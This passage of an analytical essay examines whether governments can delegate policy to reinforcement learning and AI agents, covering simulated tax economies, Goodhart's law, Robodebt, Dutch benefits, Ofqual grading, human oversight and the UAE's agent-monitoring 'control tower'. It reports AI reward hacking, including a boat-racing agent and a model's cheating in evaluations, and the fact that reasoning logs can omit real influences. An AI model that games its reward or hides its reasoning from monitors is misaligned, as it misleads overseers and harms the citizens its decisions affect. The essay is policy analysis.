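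The gains are also suspiciously large, because economists do not expect a change in tax rates to double a country's welfare. Each simulated worker's welfare included a large penalty if the language model predicted that the worker would be dissatisfied with the tax. The workers' biographies partly determined those predictions. One described an entrepreneur for whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success", so it would not be a new finding if that worker objected to higher taxes. The starting incomes matched the census well, but Karten and colleagues did not check whether real entrepreneurs or teachers change their hours the way the simulated ones did.

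The tax-setter also did better when it changed rates less often. It reached only 62% of the best known welfare when it changed them every 8 steps, but 90% when it waited 128 steps, because it could measure a tax's effect only after people had finished adjusting. Real people may take years to change careers or move house in response to a tax, so a government system that revised rates every year might learn mostly from half-finished reactions.

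*TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language model beat the Saez formula in a comparison of four simulated tax systems. The two studies' results conflict, so the ranking seems to depend on the simulated economy as much as on the method. *TaxAgent* also tested its taxes on simulated people, so it remains uncertain whether the results would hold for real people.

Some simulations do better at reproducing known findings about people. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes AgentSociety, in which 10,000 language-model agents reproduced findings on political polarisation and basic income. But those findings may have been in the model's training data, so reproducing them doesn't show that the simulation can predict how people would react to a new policy, whose results can't be in that data.

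### A check against real households

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, made the most serious comparison with real data. They trained simulated households on American spending surveys from 2014 to 2018 and tested them on surveys from 2020 to 2024. The overall spread of simulated household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. The model's forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital.

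These numbers make the model look more useful for delegation than it is. The simulation began from what each household had spent at an earlier interview, and most households spend roughly what they spent before. Predicting the effect of a new tax means predicting changes in what households do, and the model did this poorly. A forecast that gave every household the average change would have an error of 100% on the researchers' scale. The model's error was 88% for spending and 94% for hours worked, so it explained only about a fifth of the variation in spending changes and a tenth of the variation in changes in hours. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee would require far greater accuracy.

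A model can predict individuals badly and still get the average right, which is often all a finance ministry needs. The harder problem is that nobody can observe what people would have done under a policy the government didn't adopt. Mi and colleagues acknowledge this. They compared their model with an established economic model from 1999 on a hypothetical increase in government borrowing, and some of the short-run effects agreed. That is reassuring, but both models could be wrong in the same way.

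They also let a language model try out tax policies in the simulated economy before it chose one. During a simulated epidemic, this gave 10.29% higher simulated GDP than letting it choose directly. Trying policies in a simulator should help when the results are also measured in a simulation.

### What the reply to Lucas assumes

The AI Economist and its successors answer part of Lucas's objection. Their simulated people don't repeat old habits when taxes change, and a government that used these models would not be misled by the car-tax rule if the simulated buyers could wait. But the designers have replaced an assumption about behaviour with assumptions about what people want and how they learn. If the simulated workers dislike work more than real ones do, they will react too strongly to every tax, and more training will not correct this.

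Some researchers try to learn these hidden characteristics from data. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model that infers traits such as skill or preference from how simulated people respond to a series of rules, then predicts how each person will respond to the next rule. This helps the rule-setter learn from fewer interactions, which would matter a great deal if each interaction were a year of real tax policy. But the method assumes that people's traits never change and that a person with given traits always follows the same pattern of response. Lucas's objection then applies in a new form, because living under a tax system for ten years may change what people think is fair, how much they trust the government and how good they are at avoiding tax.

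The simulations also leave out much of Kydland and Prescott's problem. In the AI Economist, the tax-setter announces the rates before anyone starts work and can't raise them once the houses are built. Real governments sometimes do raise taxes afterwards, for instance by imposing a windfall tax on profits that firms have already earned. A simulation could include the temptation to do this, but its designers would have to decide how far people trust the government, which depends on the country and on how the last government behaved.

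Rawat concludes more generally that RL's successes depend on accurate simulators, such as those for board games and robots. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a society. The evidence so far therefore supports using these systems to look for loopholes and suggest policies worth testing. None of the studies above shows that such a system can predict how a real population will respond to a tax it has never faced.

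### When a measure becomes a target

Even a government that predicted people's behaviour well would have to reward its system for something measurable. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. He was writing about the money supply, but people now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

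Part of the effect occurs even when nobody cheats. Suppose a planner tests 100 public policies in a simulator and picks the one with the highest score. The policies' true effects and the simulator's errors both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner will appear to gain about 3.5 but will actually gain about 1.8, because the planner has selected for lucky errors as well as good policies. The expected overestimate is much larger when a system searches billions of policies than when a minister compares three.

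People who are judged by a measure learn what it rewards. In the early 2000s the English health service set numerical targets for its hospitals and ambulance services, published ratings and put managers' jobs at risk if targets were missed. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their recorded times to bring them under the limit. The services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls to over 50%.

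Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, which was probably in part a real success. But some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came through the door. The worst case was an eye hospital in Bristol that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result.

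Reported waiting times improved a great deal, but the government had done too little independent checking for anyone to know how much of the improvement was real. Rather than rejecting targets, Bevan and Hood suggested more audits and less predictable assessment, so that managers couldn't tell exactly what would count. This would be awkward for supporters of delegation, who often argue that a machine's goals would be open to public debate. The more precisely a government publishes its reward, the easier it is for people to game.

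### Systems that game their own rewards

A hospital manager under pressure may still care about patients, but an RL system optimises only its reward. If the health service rewarded a system for the share of ambulances that arrived within eight minutes, reaching a patient nine minutes away would add nothing to the reward. The system would send the ambulance to anybody closer, and the patient could wait an hour without lowering the score more than a nine-minute wait would.

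Reward hacking means gaining a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. It crashed and caught fire, but scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Similarly, the agents in Kandasamy's simulated economy scored well on a welfare measure with little redistribution. More capable AI systems still have this problem. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

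Letting a machine choose the means to a political goal would therefore expose the measure of success to gaming by both the people being measured and the machine. Taxpayers or hospitals would look for easy ways to satisfy the system, while the system searched for easy ways to increase its reward. The same shortcut could even benefit both. If an ambulance service reclassified its difficult calls, its figures and the system's reward would both improve, so the service would have no reason to report the problem and the system would gain no reward by reporting it.

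Designers often notice such behaviour and correct the reward. The burning boat was easy to spot, but it took clinical incident reports to reveal what had happened to the eye patients in Bristol, because the waiting-time data would not have shown it. A government can reduce the danger by keeping some measures out of the reward and checking them separately, with random audits by people who don't report to the system's owners. In some tasks, such as border testing in Greece, people also have little to gain from gaming the system.

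### Seawalls and the people behind them

The sea doesn't react to government policy as taxpayers do, so flood protection is a much better candidate for RL than taxation, even though its decisions are large and their results take decades. In *Reinforcement learning–based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025), Feng, Lin and colleagues used RL to plan seawalls for Manhattan. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so a city may waste money if it builds a high wall now or suffer a flood if it builds a low one. The system learned a rule for raising the wall in stages as new measurements of sea level came in, using a reward based on construction costs and expected flood damage.

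In simulations, this rule reduced the expected net cost compared with conventional planning methods by 6 to 36% under moderate greenhouse gas emissions and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. The ranges are wide because the saving depends heavily on which method the rule is compared with. The researchers also found that the system coped better than the alternatives with extreme outcomes and with mistaken assumptions about the climate. No city has tested the rule, and a wall is hard to undo. But the errors in such a model come from nature, and planners can reduce them by measuring more carefully, since the sea does not react to predictions.

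However, people react to flood walls, which makes Kydland and Prescott's flood plain a good example. Suppose property worth 1 billion stands in an area that floods completely once in 50 years on average, so expected damage is 20 million a year. A wall reduces the risk to once in 200 years and the expected damage to 5 million a year. If the wall makes people feel safe and they build until the property is worth 4 billion, which geographers call the levee effect, expected damage returns to 20 million a year and the city has also paid for the wall. An RL system that treated the amount of property as fixed would overestimate the benefit of walls, and one that responded to each new building with a higher wall would encourage still more building.

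Kydland and Prescott had in mind a law against building on the flood plain, which a legislature can pass without any optimisation. With that law in place, the machine mostly has to predict how water and concrete behave, so its calculations become more reliable. The steel in a bridge doesn't react to the maintenance rule either, but a contractor who is paid for every repair might rate the bridge as Poor a little too readily. Even for infrastructure, it makes sense to ask how much of a system's reward depends on people who know about the rule and gain from defeating it.

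### Predictions made in advance

A government would have to compare a simulation's predictions with what real taxpayers do to find out whether simulated taxpayers can replace Lucas's missing evidence. If it were considering a more generous tax credit for low-paid workers, the simulator's team would first publish its predictions for employment, hours, revenue and how people will game the credit. Economists using ordinary elasticity estimates would also publish theirs before the change, as would someone who predicts no reaction. The government would then introduce the credit in stages, choosing by lottery which regions go first.

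Whole regions would have to take part, because a trial with scattered individuals would miss effects like the one on wood prices in the AI Economist. If changes in employment normally vary between regions with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the trial would need about 16 regions in each group to reliably detect an effect of 2 points, and about 63 to detect an effect of 1 point. There are enough American states to detect the 2-point effect but not the 1-point effect, so smaller labour markets would be better.

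The trial would also have to be long. People may work more during a two-year tax cut because they know it will end, which is Lucas's objection again. The American experiments with a guaranteed income in Seattle and Denver in the 1970s dealt with this by enrolling some families for three years and others for five, then comparing them. People also take time to learn how to game the rules, so auditors would need to check a random sample of claims every year, using measures that the system isn't rewarded for.

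A second round would be the most informative part of the trial. The team would let the system revise the credit, publish new predictions and try the revised version in other regions, where people had already heard about the first. If the simulator still predicted better than the economists, supporters could fairly claim that machines can anticipate people's reactions as well as learn from them. If it did well in the first round but badly in the second, people would have adapted faster than the model, and a government would be wise to limit such systems to seawalls, border tests and other tasks where few people can gain by changing their behaviour.

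## Who answers for a decision the system chose?

Even a system that anticipates people's reactions will sometimes treat people wrongly. If a caseworker wrongly stops a family's benefits, the family can ask her for reasons and appeal to someone who can restore the money, and she or her minister may face consequences for the mistake. Accountability therefore needs someone to explain a decision, someone to correct it and someone to bear the consequences. Several governments lost at least one of these when they automated decisions. None of the best-known failures involved RL, but they are the best evidence of how accountability breaks down.

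### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government recovered welfare payments through a scheme called Robodebt. The tax office had records of people's yearly income, but their benefits depended on their fortnightly income. The scheme spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any gap between this average and what people had reported as undeclared income.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the program calculates that she owes A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,525. She owes nothing, but she has to disprove the debt with payslips that may be years old.

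This calculation was easy to explain, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using it would be unlawful without new legislation. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. It also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no court set a precedent, and it went on averaging other people's income. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court.

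The judge who approved the first settlement in 2021 said the government had wrongly claimed A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The royal commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Taxpayers have funded the repayments and compensation, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to in September 2025. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but most of them had already left and could no longer be demoted or fined.

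### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents and often treated small errors as fraud. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the state paid €8,000 and a parent could prove she had paid only €1,900 of her €2,000 share. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the whole €8,000. The authority based the rule on its strict reading of a law that parliament had passed, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019.

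From 2013, a risk model that learned from past cases scored applications, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and officials examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the officials got no explanation for a high score. An official reviewed each of these cases but couldn't have told the parent why she was under suspicion.

In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers warned in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and owed parents compensation, but her superiors did not act on it. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the matter, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prime minister Mark Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he stayed in office until 2024. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offers each at least €30,000, though some had already lost their homes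 or jobs.

### The "mutant algorithm"

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to rank their pupils in each subject, then used an algorithm to assign grades largely according to the school's past results. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, its best physics pupil was unlikely to get it. The algorithm lowered 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils in very small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept the grades their teachers had proposed.

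Pupils protested, and the government withdrew the grades after four days, but some pupils had already lost university places. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute disagreed in *Is it too soon to automate policy?* (Lago, 2021), saying that the method had done almost exactly what policymakers asked for, and that blaming it was a good way to avoid blaming the policymakers. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, but the education secretary kept his for another year.

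| | Who chose the rule | Who could have stopped it | Time until it stopped | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials and ministers | Ministers, after the 2014 legal advice | Over four years | Welfare recipients, then taxpayers |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax authority, with the court's support | Senior officials, ministers and the court | Many years | Parents and children, then taxpayers |
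| Exam grades | The education secretary set the aim and Ofqual the method | Either of them, before results day | Four days | Pupils, and two senior officials |

Being able to explain the rule wasn't enough, since averaging was as easy to explain in 2015 as in 2019. The pupils got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their classmates', and ministers wanted to please their parents. Australians on benefits received their letters one at a time, and many assumed the mistake was their own. An RL system that treats people differently and at different times would produce complaints more like the Australians'.

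### What a learning system adds

The averaging formula stayed the same until someone dropped it, so investigators could find it and ask who had approved it. A system that keeps learning changes its own rule after approval. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with thermostats. An ordinary thermostat follows a rule that an engineer wrote and can answer for. A learning thermostat revises its rule according to how well it has kept the room warm, so two that start out identical may behave differently after a winter in different homes.

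Gilbert and colleagues think it is hard to tell who is responsible for this continued training. They ask who would be to blame if someone watched violent extremist videos and the system learned to recommend nothing else. The viewer, the engineers and the company would all have contributed to this result without choosing it.

A benefits office would face the same difficulty at an appeal. If the system updates its rule every night and a hearing takes six months to arrange, the rule that refused the claim will be about 180 versions old. A tribunal can examine it only if the office has kept that version and the data it used. The office could freeze the rule until it approves a new version, but it would lose some of the benefit of learning. If Greece had taken a month to approve each update of its border-testing system, it would have targeted its tests at the previous month's outbreaks.

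Sometimes a single action also makes no sense by itself. Repairing the bridge rated Poor brings benefits only in later years, but that is easy to explain to a driver delayed by the roadworks. Suppose instead that a system learns that delaying one payment makes claimants report their earnings sooner for the rest of the year. If a woman who has reported everything correctly asks why her money is late, the true answer is that delaying payments to people like her raises the total reward, which no benefits law accepts as a reason.

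If the system was exploring, it chose the action to gather data on what would happen. A tribunal can't tell an experiment from a mistake unless the system records, at the time, how likely it was to choose each action. This record is easy to keep, and it can also be used to estimate later what a different rule would have done, as the Greek team did with its tests.

A system's learning may also weaken claims for damages. To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of careless conduct. This requirement strengthens the defence that Chapman and colleagues expect from developers, who could argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the system learned later. A court need not accept that argument. A learning system is expected to change, so releasing one without monitoring it could itself count as careless.

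### People who check machines

Most governments respond to these problems by requiring a person to review what the machine does. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. This is reassuring because it seems to leave all three parts of accountability unchanged.

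Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. He also thinks such policies do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the people who were supposed to oversee it.

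In a 2019 experiment, Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the score did not make people more accurate, while *Man and machine* (2026) says it did, although people still did worse than the algorithm alone. The second account is closer to what Green and Chen reported. Both accounts say the score affected people's judgements of Black and white defendants differently.

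A policy brief by Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify wrong recommendations or improve on them. *Man and machine* finds, however, that judges often overrule algorithms, and that in one trial they followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Overruling the algorithm did not necessarily mean correcting it, since the defendant's race and marital status helped to predict when judges would depart from the advice in sentencing. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information that it lacked.

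Human review can add errors. Suppose an official checks 200 decisions a day, and the system got four of them wrong. She corrects two of the four, but she also overturns 3% of the 196 correct ones, which is about six. That leaves about eight wrong decisions instead of four. This happens more easily when the system is more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she might overturn.

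*Better Together?* (2025) provides good evidence on the other side. It reports a field experiment in American child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers with an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income than workers alone. The algorithm never decided alone, so the researchers estimated what it would have done. The workers with its help did better than that estimate, though for disparities in children's health the difference was not statistically significant.

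These results conflict less than they seem to. Child protection workers handle cases one at a time and may know things about a family that are missing from the algorithm's data. An official who approves hundreds of similar claims a day has neither advantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions under which oversight might work: reviewers know that they may overrule the system, practise on decisions known to be wrong, suffer no career penalty for slowing things down, and can see how confident the system is. An RL system that updated every night would make the practice harder, because reviewers would be training on the errors of a rule no longer in use.

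Green would put the burden on institutions instead of the person reviewing the algorithm's output. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it won approval. The Dutch model would have been difficult to get through this process because it gave reviewers scores without reasons. Robodebt is a harder case because cabinet approved it without seeing the legal advice, and democratic approval protects people only if the agency is truthful when seeking it.

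### Reward Reports

An agency also needs to write down what it is approving. Gilbert and colleagues propose a "Reward Report", a document that sets out how designers specified an RL system and why. The designers would list the measures they considered as well as the ones they used, and state in advance what would make them revise the report. It concentrates on four design choices, which a benefits office might face as follows:

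| Design choice | What a benefits office would have to state | Risk that Gilbert and colleagues attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Whether a wrongly stopped payment counts against the system only this month, or also when the family is evicted next year | Information flowing where it shouldn't |
| Reward | Whether the system gains from recovering money or from deciding correctly | Reward hacking |
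| Information discarded | Whether it may ignore when in the year a person earned money | Regulatory capture |
| Multiple agents | What happens if tax and housing systems react to the same family | Goodhart's law |

Choosing a system's horizon, or how far ahead it plans, creates a dilemma. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car that plans only a moment ahead slams on its brakes at every stop sign, while one that plans too far ahead may crawl along to save fuel and infuriate the drivers behind it. A benefits system with a short horizon would ignore evictions, but one with a long horizon would need data on rent and family life that the office perhaps should not collect.

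Discarding information can lead to regulatory capture if a supplier's choice of what to measure becomes the regulator's only view of the problem. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to audit the reports and challenge them in court. They hope that public authorities will eventually certify designers, as they certify civil engineers before letting them build a bridge.

A Reward Report on Robodebt would have needed only one line to say that the system ignored the timing of people's earnings, and that line might have helped a welfare charity or a tribunal. But the department's lawyers had already objected in writing, so a written record is not enough unless someone outside the department can read it and has the power to stop the system. Reward Reports are also only a proposal, and only a trial in a real agency would show whether they prevent mistakes.

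### Duties to give reasons

The law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to state briefly why they refuse a request. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give people notice of its reasons and a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge an agency by the reasons it relied on at the time. That rule can be hard to satisfy with RL, because many tools for explaining complex models produce an explanation after the decision. If the explanation doesn't match how the system chose, the agency is defending its decision with a reason it didn't rely on.

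American law requires agencies to explain much less about whom they investigate. Courts rarely make a tax office explain why it audited one person and not her neighbour. The duty to give reasons is therefore weakest for audits and inspections, where it would matter soonest because agencies are most likely to use RL for those tasks.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. An agency might try to avoid the rule by having an official sign everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to a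 clear explanation of the principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough.

The EU's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing students and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Suppliers must document these systems and design them to keep logs and allow human oversight. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the system played. Walter complained in 2023 that the Act ignored the possibility that overseers would fail. The final text does require that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, but overseers who are aware of it may still miss errors.

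An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the Act, a substantial change to a system normally requires a new assessment, but changes the system makes as it learns are exempt if the supplier planned and documented them at the first assessment. A regulator would therefore approve a range of possible rules instead of a single rule. This is a sensible compromise if the range is narrow, such as a rent subsidy that may move between two limits. But if the supplier writes only that "the system may adjust its selection criteria", the approval would cover almost any rule the system adopts.

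The Act also has gaps. It is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a European Robodebt could fall outside it. Its list of high-risk uses mainly covers decisions about individuals and doesn't include setting tax rates for a whole country, although Sætra and other supporters of delegation would hand over that kind of power.

### The United Arab Emirates

The largest current attempt to let AI act for a government is in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of all government sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years. He called AI an "executive partner" that could carry out sequences of actions without human intervention. These agents don't learn from the results of public policy, as a reinforcement learning system would, but they raise many of the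 same questions about who answers for what they do.

The first agents were more modest than the announcement. The National reported in May that they would work on procurement, tax auditing, "customer happiness" and technical support. Three of the four mostly assist staff, for example by finding information for those who answer the public's questions, and the tax agent helps to check data. In August officials held a workshop to begin work on using agents in strategy and public policy too, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). That use is closer to delegating the choice of means.

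In October Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, described how the government plans to keep control of its AI agents. Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* reports that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs the agent's actions and each step of its reasoning. People and other AI systems audit the logs continuously. Al Olama said the government had mapped all its services and found that about 30% carry more risk than it will tolerate. He called any decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line", and said that if an agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible.

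This is a clearer answer than Robodebt's victims got, and the mapping is a good idea that other governments could copy. But the target leaves little room for caution because, if the percentages refer to the same services, half of the total is about 71% of those the government considers safe enough.

The red line will also be hard to draw. The government's planned personal assistant, Mira, will initially focus on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Most people who work in the UAE are foreigners, and a foreigner without a work permit loses her livelihood. An agent harms her if it refuses the permit or loses her file, but not if it renews the permit, so the government could let agents approve applications and leave every refusal to a person. Someone would then also have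 to look for applications that an agent had neither approved nor passed on.

The logs help explain decisions, but even a complete log of an agent's "thoughts" may leave out some of the reasons. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that a language model's written reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer. The logs will also contain far too many entries for people to read. If the agents took a million actions a day, inspectors who checked 2,000 at random would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one example of an error that occurs once in a thousand actions, but they would almost certainly miss an error that affects ten people.

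Checking whether an agent stayed within its authority requires a reliable record of what it may do. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist assessed in November how well governments can check agents that act for citizens and companies. She rated systems for identifying the person who approves an action as strong, but the means of confirming that the action falls within the agent's authority as still "to be built". Her assessment covered governments in general, not the UAE's control tower.

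Most published results measure activity. The state news agency's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) says that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews some licences automatically and has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversational AI. It also says Dubai's electricity and water authority turned 16 of its 21 services into AI-enhanced, autonomous ones in under 90 days. But 13 of those 16 share one framework for reconciling payments, so this looks more like a single back-office improvement than 16 separate ones. The agency gives no error rates, number of appeals or independent evaluation.

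The cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, and Mira will open to the public in March 2027. The cabinet aims to halve the time operations take and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). If 95% of decisions are correct today, accuracy can't rise by 90%. The cabinet may mean that errors should fall by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%. A target this ambiguous would make a poor reward for any system.

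Naming a responsible institution also helps people only if they can hold it to account. A court ended Robodebt, and journalists and a parliament exposed the Dutch scandal. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* points out that the UAE has no democratic checks and limited press freedom. The government may well learn from the control tower when an agent goes wrong, but residents will depend on the government to tell them.

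### Other governments and a minister without a salary

Elsewhere, organisations have given agents less autonomy. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published interviews with 25 companies and public bodies on 16 September 2026. None of them said it had given agents unlimited autonomy, according to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026). Most limited the agents' tasks and required a person to approve any irreversible action, such as making a payment or deleting data. They still had trouble deciding who is responsible when several organisations build and run a system together. The researchers had approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese, so the interviews don't represent governments in general.

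Nine days later, an OECD working group of officials from several governments described how people and agents divide the work much as supporters of RL do, with a person setting the goal and boundaries and the system planning the steps. *Governing with agentic AI* says that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements needed to keep such systems safe. The officials were giving their own views, not the OECD's, and had only just begun their work.

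Albania made the boldest claim, probably with the least to support it. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Albania's constitution doesn't provide for a minister who isn't a person, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so he is legally answerable for what it does.

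Under that arrangement, voters at least know whom to blame. But the software still depends on people who could be bribed. By December 2025, prosecutors were investigating leaders of the state agency that developed Diella over alleged tender-rigging. The allegations are against those leaders and don't show that Diella itself failed. Rama's government has yet to publish evidence that Diella has made procurement less corrupt. A useful test would be whether losing bidders can get reasons for a decision and have it overturned.

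### Planted errors

A government could measure much of this before it gave a system real power. For example, a benefits office might want to use RL to decide which claims to examine and what to do about them. Auditors would add old claims with known errors to the work of three teams. One team would decide claims on its own, one would review the decisions of a fixed rule, and one would review those of the learning system. The auditors would record how many errors each team caught, how many correct decisions it wrongly changed, and how long wronged claimants would have waited for their money. With 300 planted errors per team, they would detect the difference between a team that catches 80% of errors and one that catches 70% about four times out of five.

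Six months later, an independent tribunal would pick some of the decisions and ask the office to explain them using only its stored records. The office would pass if it could reproduce each decision and give a ground that the law accepts, including for actions that were part of a sequence or an experiment. If it did this as well for the learning system's decisions as for its caseworkers' decisions, critics would have to give up the claim that nobody can explain what RL does. If officials approved the planted errors, the office couldn't count their review as a safeguard and would do better with a simpler rule.

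No experiment can show who will bear the consequences, because that depends on what people do after a real failure. The government could commit itself beforehand by naming the minister who answers for the system and requiring her department to pay compensation from its own budget. The UAE could already publish part of the evidence, since its control tower logs every action. The most useful figures would be how many residents challenged an agent's decision, how many of them won and how long the challenges took.
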